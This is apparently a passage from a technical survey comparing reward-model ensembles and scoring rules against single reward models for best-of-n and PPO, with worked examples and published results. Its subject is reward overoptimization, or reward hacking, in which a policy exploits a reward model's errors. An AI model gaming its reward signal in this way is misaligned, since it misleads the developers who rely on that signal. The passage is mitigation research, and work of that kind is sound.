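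Other ensemble papers are less careful about alignment. Coste and colleagues describe no alignment step, although they use the minimum of the members' scores. Members that start from the same pretrained model and are trained on the same data may well end up with similar zero points, but training doesn't guarantee it. Zhai and colleagues apply the preference loss to the average of the members' scores, so the loss doesn't constrain any single member's zero point, and part of the disagreement they measure could be meaningless.

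A figure in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), shows that ten reward models trained with the same data and settings gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Raw scores for a single response mix real disagreement with differences in the models' zero points, so the spread alone doesn't show how much the models would disagree about which answer is better.

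### The scoring rules

Let r₁, …, r_k be the aligned scores that the members give one response. Most papers choose among five rules:

- Mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- Median: the middle score, once the scores are in order
- Worst-case: min(r₁, …, r_k)
- Mean-minus-variance: m − λ·v, where v is the average of (rᵢ − m)²
- Mean-minus-standard-deviation: m − w·√v, where w is a weight

Coste and colleagues test the mean, worst-case (the minimum) and mean-minus-variance. Eisenstein and colleagues test the mean, the median, worst-case and mean-minus-standard-deviation with w = 1. Zhang and colleagues compare the mean with mean-minus-standard-deviation, and Ahmed and colleagues use only the minimum, partly because it is simple. Zhai and colleagues also penalise the standard deviation, but they first subtract its running average over earlier responses, so a response with a typical level of disagreement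 is not penalised.

Mean-minus-variance penalizes small disagreements less than the standard deviation penalty does, and large ones more. Suppose four of five members give the same score and the fifth gives a score D points lower. The standard deviation is 0.4·D and the variance is 0.16·D². With w = 1 and λ = 0.5, a one-point disagreement gives a standard deviation penalty of 0.4 and a variance penalty of 0.08. The two penalties are equal at D = 5, and at D = 10 the variance penalty is 8 and the standard deviation penalty 4.

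The right value of λ, the weight on the variance penalty, also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so values of λ can't be compared directly between reward models whose scores have different scales. Papers define variance differently too. Some divide the sum of squared deviations of the k scores by k − 1 instead of k. With five scores, this makes the variance 25% larger, so λ = 0.4 with k − 1 gives the same penalty as λ = 0.5 with k.

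### Three responses and five members

Suppose five aligned members score three responses to the same prompt. Response A is decent, and all five give it similar scores. Response B has a flaw that only the fifth member detects. Response C is bad, but all five score it too high.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 3.5, 3.4, 3.6, 3.3, −0.8 | 4.0, 3.9, 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 |
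| Mean | 2.00 | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Median | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Worst-case | 1.8 | −0.8 | 3.9 |
| Mean-minus-variance (λ = 0.5) | 1.99 | 1.15 | 4.00 |
| Mean-minus-standard-deviation (w = 1) | 1.86 | 0.90 | 3.94 |

If the policy produces only A and B, the mean and the median select B, the median by a wider margin because it ignores an outlier in either direction. The three cautious rules select A, except that mean-minus-variance selects B when λ is below about 0.21. But the cautious rules would select A even if B were an unusually good answer that the fifth member had scored too low.

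The comparison of A and B also depends on the members' scores being aligned. Adding 3.4 to both of the fifth member's scores changes none of its preferences, but raises its score for B to 2.6, close to the others, and its score for A to 5.5, far from the others. Worst-case scoring then gives A 1.8 and B 2.6, and mean-minus-variance gives A 1.68 and B 3.22, so both methods now select B.

When C is included, it scores highest under every rule. Members often agree on a bad response because they learned the same habits from the same pretrained model and comparisons. A cautious rule can shift the policy towards such a response. If the three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy π* under the mean produces C 72% of the time and B 18%. Under mean-minus-variance, B falls to 5%, but C rises to 84%, while the decent response A rises only from 10% to 11%.

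### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, worst-case and mean-minus-variance rules are limits or approximations of a single expression. They treat the reward of a response as an uncertain quantity with a probability distribution p, and imagine an adversary who may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q. The adversary wants the average reward to be low but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

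r̃ = minimum over Q of [ average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ].

The minimisation works in the same way as the one for the optimal policy. Let Q* be p reweighted by exp(−r/β), so that low rewards gain probability. Substituting the definition of Q* gives

average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)] + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*),

where E is the average under p. The first term on the right doesn't depend on Q, and the second is never negative and is zero when Q equals Q*. Therefore

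r̃ = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)].

For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/k, so the adversary only reweights the members. On response B with β = 1, it puts 95% of the weight on the fifth member. The weighted average score falls to −0.57, and adding the KL term of 1.32 gives r̃ = 0.75.

Putting all the weight on the lowest member incurs a penalty of β · log k, so r̃ always lies between the lowest score and the lowest score plus β · log k. As β goes to zero, this range shrinks to the lowest score, which gives worst-case scoring. As β grows, the penalty for unequal weights increases, so the adversary's weights approach equality and r̃ approaches the mean.

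Mean-minus-variance comes from assuming that p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(−r/β) moves it down by σ²/β without changing its width. The KL divergence for a shift s is s²/(2σ²), so the adversary pays β · (σ²/β)²/(2σ²) = σ²/(2β). The total is

r̃ = μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β) = μ − σ²/(2β),

which is mean-minus-variance with λ = 1/(2β). If p is not normal, this is only the start of a series. The next term is κ₃/(6β²), where κ₃ measures skew, and it is negative when the distribution has a long tail of low scores.

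A similar argument covers the standard-deviation rule, which Hahami and colleagues don't discuss. If the adversary is limited to ε nats instead of penalized per nat, it can shift a normal distribution down by up to σ·√(2ε). Mean-minus-standard-deviation with w = 1 therefore corresponds to an adversary limited to half a nat. The median doesn't fit this family, since an adversary trying to lower the score wouldn't discard the lowest one.

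The normal approximation breaks down on response B, whose scores are far from normal.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Mean-minus-variance for B | Full formula for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.46 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | −4.65 | −0.48 |

At β = 10 the two agree. At β = 1 the approximation gives too high a reward because it leaves out the skew. At β = 0.2 it gives −4.65, far below the lowest member score of −0.8. With the k − 1 variance that Hahami and colleagues use, it gives −6.46. Reweighting the members can't produce a reward below the lowest score. The paper illustrates this with its own example, a ten-member ensemble in which eight members score a response highly and two flag it.

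Mean-minus-variance has a related defect even when β isn't low. If all five members score a response at 2, its reward is 2. If one score rises to 6, the mean rises to 2.8, but with λ = 0.5 the reward falls to 1.52. In general, raising a member's score lowers the reward once that score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. The full formula with β = 1 gives 2.22 in this example, and its reward never falls when a member's score rises.

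These failures matter because an ensemble is meant to catch responses that most members overrate and one or two don't. The scores for such a response are skewed, so the normal assumption is weakest there. Hahami and colleagues read the success of mean-minus-variance in earlier experiments as a sign that scores in real ensembles are fairly symmetric. Despite the failures, they recommend mean-minus-variance over the full formula for ensembles of three to ten members, because so few scores give a poor picture of the distribution's shape. Few scores also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five draws from a normal distribution.

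### Tying the variance weight to the KL coefficient

If the β in the adversary's penalty is the same β that holds the policy near the reference, then β determines λ. A developer who sweeps ten values of β would test ten settings instead of fifty, which reduces the advantage the ensemble gets from having more settings to tune. λ also adjusts correctly to a change of scale, because it halves when a developer doubles both the scores and β.

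The derivation does not require the KL coefficient and the adversary's coefficient to be equal, however. The first controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving, while the second controls how much to distrust the reward models. Hahami and colleagues say that the two play distinct roles and that they tie them for simplicity. They also allow the adversary's coefficient to be cβ for some constant c, which gives λ = 1/(2cβ), so λ can again be chosen independently of β. By averaging over the uncertain reward with Bayes' rule, they derive an optimistic counterpart, β · log E[exp(r/β)]. For a normal distribution this is μ + σ²/(2β), so disagreement raises the score. The pessimistic formula penalizes disagreement only because it assumes an adversary.

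Published settings are far from the tied value. In their main PPO experiments, Coste and colleagues used mean-minus-variance with λ = 0.5 and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The formula gives λ = 50 for that coefficient, so their setting corresponds to c = 100. With λ = 50, response A would earn only 1.0, although every member gave it at least 1.8, and it would lose to a response that every member scored at exactly 1.2. At KL coefficients this low, a developer who wants to keep the penalty tied to the KL coefficient should use the full formula, which gives A 1.82, or the minimum.

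The paper reports no training of policies or reward models, and its only figure is the ten-member illustration. It supports λ = 1/(2β) only with a derivation and does not test whether this tied value works better than a tuned λ. Zhai and colleagues used separate coefficients for the KL and uncertainty penalties in their 2024 experiments, and argued that the two penalties have different effects. A policy will occasionally generate a poor text to which it assigns low probability. The log-ratio for that text can be small or negative, so the KL penalty barely discourages it, but the ensemble members' scores for it may still differ widely.

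Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by the variance of the members' scores, v, instead of subtracting the variance from the score. The reward for a response is then its mean score, m, minus v · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], so moving away from the reference policy is penalized more where the members disagree. This keeps a disputed response near its original probability, whereas mean-minus-variance can push the policy away from it. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(m/(βv)), which depends on the ratio of mean to variance.

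That ratio depends on the zero point even when all the members share it. With β = 1, the exponent is 100 for response A and 0.9 for response B. If every member's score for both responses drops by 3, which changes no member's preferences, the exponents become −50 and −0.14, and the policy favours B. The exponent for response C, which has a tiny variance, is 1,000 before the shift and 250 after it. The rule therefore moves the policy fastest towards responses whose scores the members agree on, including those they all score too highly.

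## Best-of-n results when n is tuned

Best-of-n has no KL penalty coefficient (β) to tune, so a fair comparison tests the ensemble and the single reward model each at its own best n, where true quality peaks.

Finding the best n takes much less compute than sweeping β, because nobody has to retrain a policy. Coste and colleagues generated one pool of N answers per prompt, sorted it by reward-model score, and worked out the result for every n from the same pool. If n answers come out of the pool at random, the answer in place i, counting from the lowest score, is the best of them with probability

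C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives an unbiased estimate of what best-of-n would achieve.

Human raters can't label thousands of answers per prompt, but they only need to label the winning answer at each n. Suppose the sweep covers n = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192, taking the first n answers from the pool each time. Each doubling has a 1/2 chance of changing the winner, so the raters see an average of 1 + 13/2, or 7.5, different answers per prompt.

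### Why there is usually one best n

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and the best-scoring of many responses has usually had an error in its favour. They use the term "hacking threshold" for the setting at which true quality peaks.

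A short calculation shows where the threshold lies. Let u again be a response's rank under the reward model, from 0 to 1, and let q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. Best-of-n returns rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Differentiating the logarithm of this density with respect to n gives 1/n + log u, which averages zero under best-of-n. The rate at which true quality changes with n is therefore

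covariance of q(u) and log u, among the responses that best-of-n currently returns.

As n increases, true quality improves as long as the responses that the reward model ranks higher are better on average, and declines once they are worse. The same condition determines the best β in penalised training, so finding the best n also takes a sweep.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-n and several related methods, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as optimization increases. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that in the reward model's ranking, responses are worthless (a quality of 0) in the bottom half, good (a quality of 1) from there to the 99th percentile, worthless exploits up to the 99.99th, and good again above that. Average quality then climbs to 0.93 at n = 6, falls to about 0.05 near n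 = 460 and is almost 1 at n = 100,000. The conclusion holds if q(u), the quality at rank u, rises up to some rank and falls after it, which is the ordinary pattern of overoptimization. Since nobody knows q(u) in advance, sweeping the whole range of n that compute allows is safer than stopping at the first decline.

The tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the threshold using responses that have both a reward-model score and a true score. It fits n to labelled data, which a fair single-model baseline requires.

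### Gains measured at n = 12,500

Coste and colleagues report the largest published gains for ensembles in best-of-n. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their main experiment used five 44-million-parameter reward models, all trained on the same 46,000 prompts and evaluated with the 7-billion-parameter gold model. At n = 12,500, the ensembles improved the gold score over the average result of the five members used singly by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped.

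Worst-case scoring and mean-minus-variance showed no overoptimization at any n tried, so n = 12,500 is close to the best of those values for both rules. The single models may have peaked much earlier. The paper plots their curves but doesn't report the peak scores, or how much of each gain would remain after tuning n. If the ensemble leads the single model by a fraction g at n = 12,500, and the single model has lost a fraction L of its peak score by that point, the ensemble's lead over that peak is (1 + g)(1 − L) − 1.

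| Single model's fall from its peak by n = 12,500 | Lead over the peak, clean labels | Lead over the peak, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 75% |
| 10% | 17% | 58% |
| 20% | 4% | 40% |
| 30% | none | 23% |

With clean labels, the single model's score probably fell only slightly from its peak. Coste and colleagues flipped labels on purpose when they reproduced the overoptimization results of Gao and colleagues, because overoptimization was otherwise hard to see with n limited to 12,500. Most of the ensemble's 30% lead may therefore survive tuning n. With flipped labels, the single models did overoptimize, so tuning n must shrink the 75% lead, but the lead would disappear only if the single model had lost at least 43% of its peak score.

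Percentage gains in a reward-model score are hard to interpret because they depend on where the gold model's zero lies. Win rates avoid this problem. For each prompt, Coste and colleagues compared the gold score of the ensemble's choice with that of a single model's choice, both at n = 12,500. Mean-minus-variance won 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with a quarter of the labels flipped. The win rate is nearly the same in both cases, while the percentage gain rises from 30% to 75%, so much of that rise may come from a lower baseline score in the denominator.

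The win rates also show how little the cautious rules added to plain averaging. With flipped labels they were as follows, always against single models of the same size:

| Size of each reward model | Mean | Mean-minus-variance (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |

Worst-case scoring won 58.3% at the middle size. The mean overoptimized with flipped labels, but at the far end of its curve it was within about a point of the cautious rules at the two larger sizes. Penalising disagreement clearly helped only with the 7-million-parameter models. Averaging reduces the part of the error that varies with the random seed, but not the error that all five members learned from the same flipped labels.

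The average ensemble member is also an easy baseline to beat. Coste and colleagues note that the reward model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize while others with lower losses did, so choosing a single model by validation loss would have missed it. Tuning n separately for each member would also usually raise the baseline above the peak of the averaged curve, because the members peak at different values of n.

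The gold model rewards answers that read well, but it can't verify most facts. When a prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the three ensemble scoring rules all selected answers that named the right airport, but those answers put it 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles away.

### Gains measured at n = 32 and n = 64

Eisenstein and colleagues worked at much smaller n. Their two preference tasks were TL;DR, which is summarizing Reddit posts, and Helpfulness, which is continuing a conversation as a digital assistant. They tried n in powers of two up to 64 for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness, or about 3.2 and 2.5 nats. The win rate here is the share of prompts on which the larger evaluator model scored the chosen response above one from the reference policy. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, at the largest n, the results were:

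| Scoring rule | TL;DR, finetune | TL;DR, pretrain | Helpfulness, finetune | Helpfulness, pretrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean-minus-standard-deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Worst-case | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

With a single reward model, best-of-n beat the reference policy on an average of 85.3% of TL;DR prompts and 77.9% of Helpfulness prompts. Scoring by the mean of a finetune ensemble raised these figures by 2.0 and 2.6 points, and using the mean of a pretrain ensemble raised them by 4.7 and 3.7 points. On TL;DR, the pretrain ensemble cut the share of prompts where best-of-64 failed to beat the reference policy by about a third, from 14.7% to 10.0%.

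Scoring by the ensemble mean gave the highest win rate in every column. Worst-case scoring trailed it by 0.5 to 2.4 points, and on Helpfulness the most cautious rules kept only about a third of the finetune ensemble's advantage. The cautious rules did better with weak reward models. At 220 million parameters on TL;DR, the pretrain ensemble's win rate was 73.1% with mean-minus-standard-deviation, 72.7% with worst-case scoring and 72.1% with the mean. On Helpfulness at the same size, a finetune ensemble with worst-case scoring won 72.5%, below the average single model's 72.7%. The mean needs no extra setting, so its win rate is the fairer number to use from here on.

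These comparisons don't go far past the single model's peak. Eisenstein and colleagues also used reward models from other pretraining runs to score the responses selected by each 3-billion-parameter model. On TL;DR the average score was 2.02 at n = 16, 2.20 at n = 32 and 2.35 at n = 64. On Helpfulness it was still rising at n = 32. The scoring models were trained on the same preference data as the model they evaluated, so they may miss some overoptimization, but the curves show no sign of a peak. A developer able to draw 64 samples who tuned n for the single model would very probably have chosen 64.

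The comparison showing the ensemble's advantage is thus fair at that budget, but it doesn't cover the n where the single model peaks, which lies outside the range. It also doesn't match scoring compute. Five reward models make 320 scoring passes over 64 responses, and a developer with one reward model could use some of that compute to draw more responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 as a second evaluator, but only for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. Single reward models were again worse than ensembles on both tasks (p < 0.001). Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than the other ensembles on TL;DR, but the differences between kinds of ensemble were not significant on Helpfulness. The one-point advantage of pretrain over fine-tune ensembles on Helpfulness in the table may therefore be noise.

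The gains of 30% to 75% in one set of results and a few points of win rate in the other are not directly comparable, because they use different scales and were measured at different KL distances. A single reward model has had little chance to go wrong at 3 nats, but a small one trained on noisy labels has had much more at 8 nats. In both sets, simply averaging the ensemble's rewards gives most of the benefit. This suggests that an ensemble helps best-of-n mainly by being a more accurate reward model, and there are other ways to get one.

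### Five small models or one large one

The numbers from Eisenstein and colleagues also allow a comparison with a larger single model at roughly equal compute. Five 770-million-parameter models hold 3.85 billion parameters, 28% more than one 3-billion-parameter model, and scoring compute grows roughly in step. Five of the 220-million-parameter models hold 1.1 billion, 43% more than one of 770 million. With mean scoring, the win rates are:

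| Task | Five of 220M, finetune | Five of 220M, pretrain | One of 770M | Five of 770M, finetune | Five of 770M, pretrain | One of 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 70.0% | 72.1% | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Helpfulness | 74.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

On TL;DR, the larger single model beats the finetune ensembles by 4 to 9 points and the small pretrain ensemble by 7. The larger pretrain ensemble almost ties with it, at 85.0% against 85.3%, but takes more compute to score. The results are closer on helpfulness, where the pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models beats the single 3-billion-parameter model by 1.3 points and the finetune ensemble roughly ties with it.

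Pretraining five models with 770 million parameters takes about as much compute as pretraining one with 3 billion, or somewhat more, so a pretrain ensemble saves no compute when the models have to be pretrained from scratch. A finetune ensemble does save compute because it reuses a single small pretrained model, but in this experiment it improved results less than moving up a size did, except on Helpfulness, where the two improvements were nearly equal. The case for an ensemble in best-of-n is strongest when no pretrained model larger than its members is available.

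### Pessimism with a single reward model

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly looked for ways to make selection cautious without training several reward models. For each method, it matters whether it beats a single reward model at the best n or only at a large n.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report both numbers, which is rare. They sampled answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tried n from 1 to 512. Their method, caution, trains a small network on ordinary answers from the policy to predict one of the reward model's internal layers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so caution subtracts the squared prediction error, times a weight, from the reward model's score. The small network and the partial pass through the reward model need little compute, so scoring takes compute of the same order as one reward model and much less than five.

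True quality here is whether the answer is correct. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH-500 (harder maths problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks).

| Test | Reward model at n = 512 | Reward model at its best n | Caution at its best n | Gain over n = 512 | Gain over the best n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 11.1 points | 3.3 points |
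| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 3.8 points | 0.8 points |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 16.8 points | 1.2 points |

On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues report a relative accuracy gain of 15.5% over the baseline at n = 512 and 4.2% over the baseline at its peak. Tuning n therefore removes about 70% of the apparent improvement. On the other two tests it removes 79% and 93%, and the remaining gains are within the confidence intervals.

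The 3.3-point gain on GSM8K looks real, but the method has one more setting to tune than the baseline, the weight. In a separate sweep of this weight, the gain over the tuned single model was 0.6 points at the lowest weight tried and 3.2 at the best. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 answers, while the cautious score ranked it 996th, apparently because the solution ignored the required format.

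On the two harder tests, where the reward model was poor, Caution's penalty did better alone than combined with the reward model's score. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring that score gave a peak of 13.6% on MATH-500 and 22.9% on BigBench-Hard, which is 2.1 and 5.6 points above the reward model's best result at any n.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm with stronger guarantees but weaker results against the tuned baseline. It replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The best policy under this penalty raises a response's probability linearly, rather than exponentially, with its score above a threshold, so extreme scores count for much less. The algorithm implements this policy by rejection sampling, without training. Beyond a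 certain n, extra samples stop raising the reward-model score, so performance doesn't collapse.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can match the best achievable result when n is well chosen and the reference policy covers good responses evenly, and that it degrades when n is too large. In their experiments, they claim that InferenceTimePessimism reaches a higher maximum than best-of-n in "several instances", with the computational budget untuned. Yu and colleagues later wrote that the method struggled to beat best-of-n at an optimally tuned n in most settings. Adam Block is an author of both papers. In practice, InferenceTimePessimism protects a developer who can't tune n, though that developer must still set the strength of the χ² penalty.

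Their lower bound helps to explain what an ensemble could add. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. Let C measure how far a better policy lies from the reference, as the average under the better policy of its probability ratio to the reference. In the worst case, any method that selects with this reward model falls short of the better policy by at least

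¼ · √(C · ε²).

If the better policy is best-of-128 with perfect scores, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about 64. With a typical error ε of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.2, whatever the selection rule. An ensemble can lower ε², which a selection rule can't. If half of ε² varies from member to member, averaging five members reduces ε² by 40% and the bound by 23%. Averaging doesn't reduce the error that the members share, which may be large if they all start from the same pretrained model.

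Soft best-of-n instead draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(s·r), where r is the reward model's score and s is a sharpness setting. A very large s gives ordinary best-of-n, and s = 0 gives a random draw. As n grows, the output approaches the policy π* with β = 1/s, so choosing s sets β without any training. Khalaf and colleagues use HedgeTune to tune s in the same way as n.

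Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which adds one to a random number from a Poisson distribution and draws that many responses. Its only setting is the Poisson mean, and it stays within 0.007 nats of π* at equal expected reward when scores are uniformly distributed. Replacing any reward model's scores with their ranks makes them uniform, but it also discards how far an outlier's score lies above the rest, so Best-of-Poisson approximates a π* built on ranks. Their main claim is that hedging beats standard best-of-n, and they count tuning n as a form of hedging, so the tuned baseline is among the methods under test.

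*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft best-of-n on models that control robots, with n fixed at 75. Across 60 cases, none of the four sharpness settings was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error. The paper describes soft best-of-n as a modest mitigation. Because n was not tuned, the results don't show whether a smaller n would have worked as well as softer selection.

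The remaining option is a better reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each score from a sparse set of non-negative factors and model the uncertainty in them. In their best-of-n test, the ordinary reward model was overoptimized as the KL divergence grew, while theirs kept tracking the gold score. In the main text they describe the shape of the curves but don't compare the peaks.

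The test of accuracy on held-out comparisons did include an ensemble. With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter model, the ordinary reward model was right 68.8% of the time, the ensemble 69.9% and the new model 74.2%. With 400,000 comparisons, the figures were 72.1%, 72.8% and 77.0%. Held-out accuracy only loosely predicts how a reward model fares under optimization, but about one point is a small gain for training several models, and ten times the data improved the ordinary model by about three points.

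## PPO results when the KL coefficient is swept

Each value of the KL coefficient β requires its own PPO training run. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both swept β, and in both studies ensembles generally still beat a single reward model when each method used its best β. However, the gap was often much smaller than at a badly chosen β, and with the smallest reward models it sometimes almost vanished.

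### Cautious ensembles with a small penalty

Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps with the same policy, gold model and five 44-million-parameter reward models as in their main best-of-n experiment. For the single-model baseline, they ran PPO against each of the five reward models separately and averaged the results.

With no KL penalty, worst-case scoring and mean-minus-variance ended with higher gold scores than the plain mean or a single reward model, but still overoptimized somewhat. A penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated overoptimization for both, with no notable loss of gold reward. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, a single reward model needed β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which reduced its performance substantially.

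The single model needs twenty times the penalty to avoid overoptimizing, but developers don't have to run it at β = 0.2. The paper lists penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and its main comparison shows each method at the β that gave it the best final gold score. With clean labels, the best β was 0.01 for all four methods. With flipped labels, it was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the other three, including the single model. The single model therefore had a higher final gold score at β = 0.01, where it overoptimized, than at β = 0.2, where it didn't. For a developer, the relevant comparison is between methods at their best settings, where the single model and the cautious ensembles used the same β.

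The formula for the optimal policy π* suggests why such a small penalty was enough for the cautious ensembles. At β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.14 points makes up for a response being a million times rarer under the reference policy, while at β = 0.2 it takes about 2.8 points. A penalty of 0.01 can therefore stop a policy from moving further from the reference policy only where the reward has almost stopped rising. That probably happens with a cautious ensemble, whose score levels off once its members' scores start to diverge, while a single model's score keeps rising.

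The variance among the members' scores fits this account. With clean labels, it almost tripled during training on the mean but grew only a little during training on mean-minus-variance. With flipped labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold under the mean and by about 20% under mean-minus-variance with λ = 0.1. Mean-minus-variance kept the policy among responses that the members score similarly, but those scores may still be wrong.

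In this experiment, Coste and colleagues tuned β separately for the single model, but not its stopping time. They chose β by the gold score after 3,000 steps and compared the methods at that same step. With flipped labels, the single model's gold score had already peaked and begun to fall by then. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty did no more for gold reward than stopping early, so the comparison is missing an obvious baseline, the best checkpoint of each single-model run.

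The length of the run also affects the size of the gap. The policy changed more slowly with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, so the team trained it for 6,000 steps, and the ensembles' lead was clearer then than at 3,000. Another experiment ran for 10,000 steps with β = 0.01 and flipped labels, and the ensembles' performance stayed stable. The team concludes that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. This would be convenient, since a developer outside a synthetic experiment has no gold model to show when quality peaks. But a longer run also inflates any lead over a baseline that is getting worse.

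The ensembles' win rates against a single model, measured as in best-of-n but on answers from the final policies, were as follows.

| Reward models | Mean | Worst-case | Mean-minus-variance (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million, clean labels | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| 44 million, 25% flipped | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 7 million, 25% flipped | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, 25% flipped, 6,000 steps | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

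The standard deviations across the five single models are around three points, so the differences of one to three points between rules in the first two rows are uncertain. In the last two rows, the cautious rules score about seven or eight points higher than averaging, whereas in best-of-n they added little to averaging at the larger sizes. Averaging five 7-million-parameter models gained almost nothing over using one.

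Some of this may be an effect of β. With flipped labels at the middle size, the mean did best with a penalty ten times as large as the other methods needed. The captions for the other two sizes give no β. If the team used 0.01 for every method at those sizes, the mean ran with a β suited to the other methods, and its win rates are too low.

A higher win rate under the gold model doesn't mean that the answers are more accurate. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the single-model policy padded its answer with near-identical sentences calling the airport a major hub. The policies trained with the cautious rules avoided the repetition, but the worst-case policy put the airport 43 miles from the city and the mean-minus-variance policy put it 70 miles to the east. The single-model policy's figure of 10 miles was the closest to the true distance of about 14.

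### Each method at its own best β

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data, larger reward models and longer runs. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model on TL;DR and a small instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 on Helpfulness. They trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each value of β and kept the last checkpoint. The β values were 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3 for Helpfulness, and 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for TL;DR.

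The paper's appendix gives every policy's average reward from the larger T5 evaluator. The table below lists the best result for each method. The brackets show the β used and, for ensembles, the scoring rule: mean, median, or mean minus standard deviation (M−SD).

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Best finetune ensemble | Best pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 2.321 (0.025) | 2.562 (0.01, mean) | 2.688 (0.01, M−SD) |
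| Helpfulness, 770 million | 1.834 (0.05) | 2.204 (0.025, mean) | 2.383 (0.025, median) |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 1.432 (0.1) | 1.585 (0.05, M−SD) | 1.750 (0.05, mean) |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 1.728 (0.01) | 2.356 (0.01, mean) | 2.431 (0.01, median) |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 1.511 (0.03) | 1.659 (0.03, mean) | 2.037 (0.01, mean) |
| TL;DR, 220 million | −0.397 (0.1) | −0.359 (0.1, M−SD) | −0.250 (0.03, M−SD) |

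Both kinds of ensemble beat the single model in every row, and the pretrain ensemble always beats the finetune ensemble. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the smallest gap in score, 0.04 points for the finetune ensemble on TL;DR with 220-million-parameter models, corresponds to a 51% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The largest, 0.70 points for the pretrain ensemble on TL;DR with 3-billion-parameter models, corresponds to 67%.

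The table slightly favors the ensembles, because each of their entries is the best result across three scoring rules as well as several values of β. When the rule is fixed to the mean, which removes this advantage, the pretrain ensemble's lead on Helpfulness at 3 billion parameters falls from 0.37 points to 0.33, and the finetune ensemble's stays at 0.24. With 220-million-parameter models, the finetune ensemble leads by only 0.07 points on Helpfulness and 0.01 on TL;DR. A developer with one pretrained model of this size and a well-tuned β would have gained almost nothing by training four more reward models on it.

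No rule was consistently best. The mean gave the best result in six of the twelve ensemble entries, M−SD in four and the median in two. M−SD did well with the smallest reward models, which matches the best-of-n results on TL;DR. The appendix has no PPO results for worst-case scoring, which Eisenstein and colleagues describe as worse overall than the alternatives.

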